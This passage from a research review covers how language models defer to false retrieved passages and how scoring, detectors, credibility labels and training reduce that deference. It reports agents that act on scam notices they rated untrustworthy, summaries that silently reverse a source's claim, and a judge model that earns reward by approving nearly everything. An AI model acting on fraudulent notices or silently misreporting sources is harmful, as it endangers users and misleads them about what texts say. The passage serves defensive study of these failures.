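A score for agreement alone gives a model 1 point for repeating the passage's answer and 0 for any other reply, including flagging the passage as implausible. Repeating the answer therefore scores higher than flagging at every value of *q*, even if the passage is certainly false. *Faithfulness-QA* has 99,094 altered passages with labels of this kind, and a model that flagged all of them would score zero.

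Plain accuracy doesn't reward flags either. It gives 1 point for a true answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a flag, so repeating the passage is worth *q*, which is never less than the zero a flag earns. Accuracy can still teach a model to give its own answer. With the payoffs in the table, a stored answer that is 85% likely to be right is worth 0.70, more than a bare flag. Under the same payoffs, the flag is the best reply if the passage has a 10% chance of being right and the stored answer has a 30% chance.

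A scoring rule that rewards flagging false passages can't teach a model to flag them if every training passage is true, because every flag then loses *h* points.

### Accuracy with true and with false passages

Huang and colleagues tested each question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one. Their main score is the average of the two accuracies:

score = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

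A model that always repeats the passage scores 50%. A model that ignores every passage scores the percentage of questions it can answer from memory, and the highest possible score is halfway between that figure and 100%. GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions from memory, averaged over six datasets, so its highest possible score was 85.4%. With the passage placed in the prompt and no other changes, it scored 53.9%, only about 4 points above what it would get by always repeating the passage and 17 points below what it would get by ignoring the passages.

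For several of the datasets, GPT-4o made the false passages by rewriting true ones. To include mistakes that people had really made, the researchers also built a dataset called RedditQA from Reddit posts. A program picked out posts that made factual claims. GPT-4o then identified claims that might be wrong and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, with the post's answer as one of the wrong options. Another model checked that the post supported that option. Human annotators then checked the correct answer against authoritative sources and discarded questions they couldn't repair. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly without a passage, but only 12.5% when given the mistaken posts.

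Huang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce models' deference to supplied text. In rule-based methods, the model produces one answer from memory and one from the passage, and a fixed rule picks between them. The best rule kept the answer from memory whenever the model's confidence in it was above a threshold. In self-guided methods, the prompt includes a warning that the passage may be wrong, and the model itself weighs the passage against its memory.

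| Model | Passage placed in the prompt | Best rule | Best self-guided method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 74.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o gained 24.2 points from the self-guided method without any training. Llama-3-8B did better with a rule, apparently because it reasoned poorly about conflicts. For example, when it was asked where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years, the answer in the false passage was Philadelphia. Llama correctly recalled that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted Philadelphia because it had no information about his time in other cities.

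To improve this reasoning, the researchers used preference training with much the same loss as Context-DPO. Their preferred response always reaches the true answer, whereas Context-DPO's always follows the passage. When Llama's own answer was wrong, they showed it a true passage, asked it to explain why the passage was right, and used the explanation as the preferred response. They then told Llama, falsely, that the passage was wrong, and used its argument for its own answer as the rejected response. When Llama's own answer was right, the preferred response defended that answer against the passage.

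The training raised Llama's average score to 62.4%, compared with 53.5% for the same kind of written reasoning without training. The trained model also scored 11.4 points higher than when the passage was simply placed in the prompt. All three models date from 2024, so the gains may differ in size for current models, although Luo and colleagues' results show that the underlying problem has lasted into 2026.

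The average also obscures a drawback, because it weights true and false passages equally. The table compares Llama given the passage in its prompt with Llama after preference training. FreshQA contains many questions about facts that change.

| Dataset | Accuracy with true passages | Accuracy with false passages |
|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 89.8% → 87.5% | 9.7% → 71.6% |
| FreshQA | 91.3% → 70.0% | 2.7% → 29.3% |

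On RedditQA, the trained model does better overall unless more than about 96% of the passages are true. On FreshQA, the threshold is about 56%, so a developer with a reliable news archive would lose accuracy by using the trained model.

Huang and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a reply that only flagged the passage would count as wrong. Their method trains a model to choose the better source, but not to indicate when it has low confidence in both.

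### Detectors for false passages

A separate component can decide when to abstain. Chen and colleagues, who had studied how far Fusion-in-Decoder relies on its passages, tested this approach on passages that disagree with each other. The reader's own confidence was little help in deciding when to abstain. When they changed the answer in half of the passages that contained it, the reader's probability for the correct answer fell in only about 50% of cases on *Natural Questions*.

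They then trained a calibrator, a small classifier that decides whether the system should answer. It had to abstain when the passages supported different answers. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping names in half of the relevant passages, mixing passages for two readings of an ambiguous question, or mixing Wikipedia articles from 2018 and 2021.

| Calibrator's training data | Test on swapped names | Test on ambiguous questions | Test on changed facts |
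|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Swapped names | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Changed facts | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

The correct response was to abstain on half of each test, so a calibrator that always answered should score 50%. The much lower scores suggest that a question earned credit only if the calibrator handled both its original and its conflicting version correctly. The test on changed facts has only 55 questions.

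The calibrator trained on swapped names was almost perfect when tested on them but nearly useless on ambiguous questions. Training on ambiguous questions transferred better, despite using far fewer examples. Many datasets in this field consist of swapped names, and a model trained to flag them may learn to spot the editing instead of the conflict.

A calibrator of this kind can report that the passages disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, trained a discriminator to make that judgement for each passage. It is a single extra layer on Fusion-in-Decoder, and it learns together with the reader. The total loss is

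L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa is the usual question-answering loss. L_bce penalises the discriminator when it mislabels a passage as original or altered, and L_contra trains it to score altered passages differently from the originals retrieved for the same question. These two losses change how the reader represents each passage, so the part that writes the answer can give altered passages less weight.

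With 35% of the passages altered, the discriminator raised exact match from 30.6% to 36.4%. With no altered passages, the added caution lowered exact match only slightly, from 63.3% to 63.2%.

Hong and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages. When a quarter of the passages were altered, the trained discriminator had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 64.8%, while GPT-3.5 had 32.3% and 51.0%. Out of 1,000 passages, 250 of them altered, the discriminator would correctly flag 162 and wrongly flag about 7. GPT-3.5 would correctly flag about 127 and wrongly flag about 267. Any score with a realistic penalty for needless flags would favour the discriminator.

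Adding the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its exact match from 24.2% to 28.6% when 35% of the passages were altered. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8% with no passages, so the altered passages that the discriminator missed still lowered its accuracy considerably. The altered passages had swapped names, which the researchers considered unrealistic, and they released a harder set of false passages written by GPT-4 for later work.

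### Labels for credibility

Some evidence about a passage's reliability, such as its date and publisher, lies outside its text. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use a label of high, medium or low credibility attached to each passage. They made about 15,000 training examples from existing datasets, with labels based on how well each passage matched the question. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer to each question, had it write an explanation that took the labels into account, and trained the models to produce these explanations.

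In the tests, the label could also depend on age and source. If R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and T is the passage's age, the credibility is

min( max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S )

A highly relevant article slightly older than the threshold drops from 3 to 2. If it comes from an unreliable source, it drops to 1.

One test mixed real news with fake articles written by language models. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights scored 31.5% before this training, even when it saw the labels, and 61.3% after it. On questions about recent events, where some of the passages were outdated articles, the score rose from 67.9% to 83.5%. The training labels had reflected only relevance, so the model had apparently learned to discount passages marked as poor in general.

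The researchers already knew which articles were fake and labelled them for the model, so the result doesn't show that the model could recognise fake news. A real system would have to work out the labels itself. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the others, assuming that credible documents tend to resemble one another. This method needs no human labels, but it would probably fail when several websites copy the same mistake.

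### Rewards for correcting a false claim

Newer work uses reinforcement learning to reward models for catching errors. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a model to judge individual sentences, so that its verdicts can serve as a reward for other models. One version of the judge was rewarded only for correctness, and another for correctness and faithfulness, weighted two to one. A third version also received a bonus for identifying incorrect statements and a penalty for missing them.

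Only the version with the bonus and penalty became steadily better at finding incorrect sentences, while the other two became worse as training continued. The likely reason is that if most sentences are correct, a judge can earn nearly the full reward by approving almost everything, unless it gets extra reward for catching mistakes. The share of faulty answers that the judge recognized as faulty stayed about the same in all versions, so the bonus mainly helped it locate the errors within them.

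Benchmarks have also begun to give credit for unprompted corrections. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a flawed premise in a request for a recommendation. The 11 models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average. When a model noticed a flaw, it usually identified the right part of the request and responded sensibly, so detection was the main weakness. The benchmark includes 400 pairs of sound and flawed requests, so it can also test whether a model objects to sound ones.

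Models often don't mention that a premise is false, even when they can identify it as false. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. The rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 98.7% to 79.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models left some claims uncorrected because they were following that instruction. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of each request, so the rates for a single request may well be less extreme.

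In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words were about equally surprising to the model whether or not they were part of a task, but in its early layers they received only about 60% as much attention when they were. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added this difference as the model wrote. This raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2% on claims the model had previously left uncorrected. The model evidently had the knowledge, and rewarding it for stating that knowledge might also increase corrections.

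### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

Flagging a false claim does little good if the model still acts on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. In one false notice, a bank claims to have locked the user's account and asks for a one-time code to unlock it. Of the false notices, 79 asked for login details or payments, and 117 concerned practical matters such as schedules and locations.

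The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to do what the notice required. It could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model made a complete tool call containing the harmful details. In another condition, the model received a short warning about fraudulent notices before the task, with advice to check any such claim through an official channel.

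| Model | Harmful actions | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Harmful actions after a warning | Legitimate actions, without → with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% → 48% |

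Every model acted on many notices that it had just rated as untrustworthy. Asking for the rating made the models more careful. Without that question, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, and Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate of harmful actions rose from 29% to 48%. A test that asks about credibility first may make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Two follow-up experiments suggest that the user's request mattered more than the notice's credibility. In one, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, though legitimate actions fell by about as much. In the other, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam. The average rating dropped by almost a point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

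Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request for login details or payments but acted on 48% of the practical notices. Acting on the practical notices is easier to defend, because a model cannot check whether a fictional college has moved its deadline and the user has asked it to act. The scoring also did not distinguish between a model that acted silently and one that acted but warned the user.

The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7% and its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose that a legitimate action earns 1 point, a harmful one loses *w* points, and a share *a* of the notices are legitimate. The warning pays if

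0.22 w (1 − a) > 0.41 a

If half the notices are false, the warning is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. That ratio rises to about 17 if one notice in ten is false, and to about 184 if one in a hundred is. The warning could make sense for bank transfers, but hardly for calendar entries. More elaborate warnings that included an example of a misleading message did no better than the plain one.

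Training gave stronger protection. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The target response was to carry out the request if the notice was genuine, and otherwise to take no action and say that the message showed signs of being false or a scam. They also trained a control version of each model on only the genuine notices. They tested the models on 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages. Each table cell gives figures for the untrained model, the control and the model trained on both kinds of notice.

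| Test | Harmful actions | Legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% / 97.2% / 27.3% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% / 97.9% / 70.9% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% / 98.7% / 15.5% | 97.5% / 99.3% / 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% / 98.7% / 43.8% | 97.5% / 99.5% / 99.0% |

The control is direct evidence that training only on true examples can increase deference. After being trained on only genuine notices, both models acted on nearly every false one. This training rewarded obeying the user as well as trusting the notice, so the control doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

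Adding false notices reversed the effect, and the protection carried over from notices written by language models to real attacks. The protection was much weaker when the researchers left out the rating question, even though the training examples had not included it. Without the question, Llama's three training runs differed so much that the 95% interval for the change from the control ran from a 62-point fall to an 8-point rise. The researchers tested two small models, used the same four tools in training and testing, and did not check general abilities. When they also gave the trained models a warning with examples, harmful actions fell to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma, but legitimate actions fell to 76.0% and 71.6%.

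### If the model is out of date

The most serious objection to rewarding flags is that the model, not the passage, may be wrong, as it would be if it flagged a report that Spain had won the 2026 World Cup. Llama's loss of 21 points on true FreshQA passages suggests that this is a real problem.

The scoring rule allows for this, because *q* should depend on the kind of fact and the date. To learn this, a model needs training examples in which a true passage corrects an outdated answer. Huang and colleagues' pairs include cases where the model has to give up its own answer, and Pan and colleagues' labels account for age. Neither method removes the problem, since a date doesn't show whether a particular fact has changed.

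Flagging a passage as implausible also does less damage than refusing to believe it. The model could answer that Spain are the champions according to the report, and add that the last winner it knew of was Argentina. The user gets the right answer and learns why it might be doubted. A scoring rule that penalizes such a remark only slightly, but penalizes answering "Argentina" heavily, would encourage this.

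### Doubt about everything

A model can also lower its error rate on false passages by distrusting every passage. Kanaan and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how warnings changed credibility ratings. They separated a general shift towards lower ratings from the ability to tell genuine text from generated text. They measured that ability as the chance that a random genuine item gets a higher rating than a random generated one. For Llama, three different messages, one of them unrelated to misinformation, made the ratings more sceptical but changed this chance by no more than about half a percentage point.

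That experiment is weak evidence about falsehoods, because the generated texts were rarely false. Annotators checked 150 of them and found 8 misleading and none verifiably false. But the experiment does show why a drop in trust isn't by itself an improvement.

Training on true passages matched in style to the false ones should reduce indiscriminate doubt, and reporting the two error rates separately would reveal any that remains. Hong and colleagues' discriminator had almost no effect on accuracy when every passage was unaltered, so caution doesn't have to be indiscriminate. Developers also have to base the penalty for needless flags on how often passages are false in actual use. Otherwise, a training set with equal numbers of true and false passages would teach a model to greatly overestimate that rate.

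### Reporting a claim and doubting it

Some tasks require the answer the passage gives, whether or not it is true. A reader who asks what a character in a novel did doesn't want a fact-check, and someone studying health misinformation needs an accurate summary of a false article. Rewarding a model for flagging implausible passages could make it worse at both tasks.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found that models already summarize documents less faithfully when the documents contradict their beliefs. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim matched or contradicted what models believe. They asked models for summaries and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the contradicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.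 Some refused or softened the claim, while others reported its opposite without telling the reader.

In one model, Tulu-3 with 70 billion parameters, preference training reduced faithful summaries from 90.9% after instruction tuning to 36.3%, and raised silent reversals from 6.2% to 46.9%. The documents were formal reports on health, science and social groups, written for the test. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the seven models tested almost never reversed a claim, though they often weakened it. A silent correction gives the reader a false idea of the source, even though it may look like healthy scepticism.

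A better reply reports the claim as the passage's own and states any doubt separately, much as *DisentQA* trained T5 to give two answers. The scoring rule changes slightly in this case. A properly attributed report is accurate even if the claim is false, so it incurs no penalty for a wrong answer. The model earns the same credit for the report either way, and has to decide only whether to add the doubt, which pays if

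g(1 − q) − hq > 0, or q < g / (g + h)

With *g* at 0.5 and *h* at 1, the threshold is one third, compared with 0.43 for a plain question. For fiction and hypothetical questions, an objection has no value to the user, so *g* is zero and flagging never improves the score. The hard part is telling from the request which task the user has in mind, and a model can learn that only from examples of each. The flag would also need its own label, since "no answer" in SQuAD 2.0 means only that the passage lacks an answer.

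Instructions can discourage such replies. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to stay faithful and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. It helped most models, but it lowered Gemma-3 12B's share of faithful summaries by 26.3 percentage points on one group of sensitive documents. Without the prompt, that model had often reported the claim and added a disclaimer, which the prompt forbade.

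Changing the reward worked better than the prompt did for Gemma. The researchers rebuilt the preference-training pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed documents were preferred, then repeated only that stage with a model of their own. The gap in faithfulness between documents the model agreed with and those it did not agree with fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.
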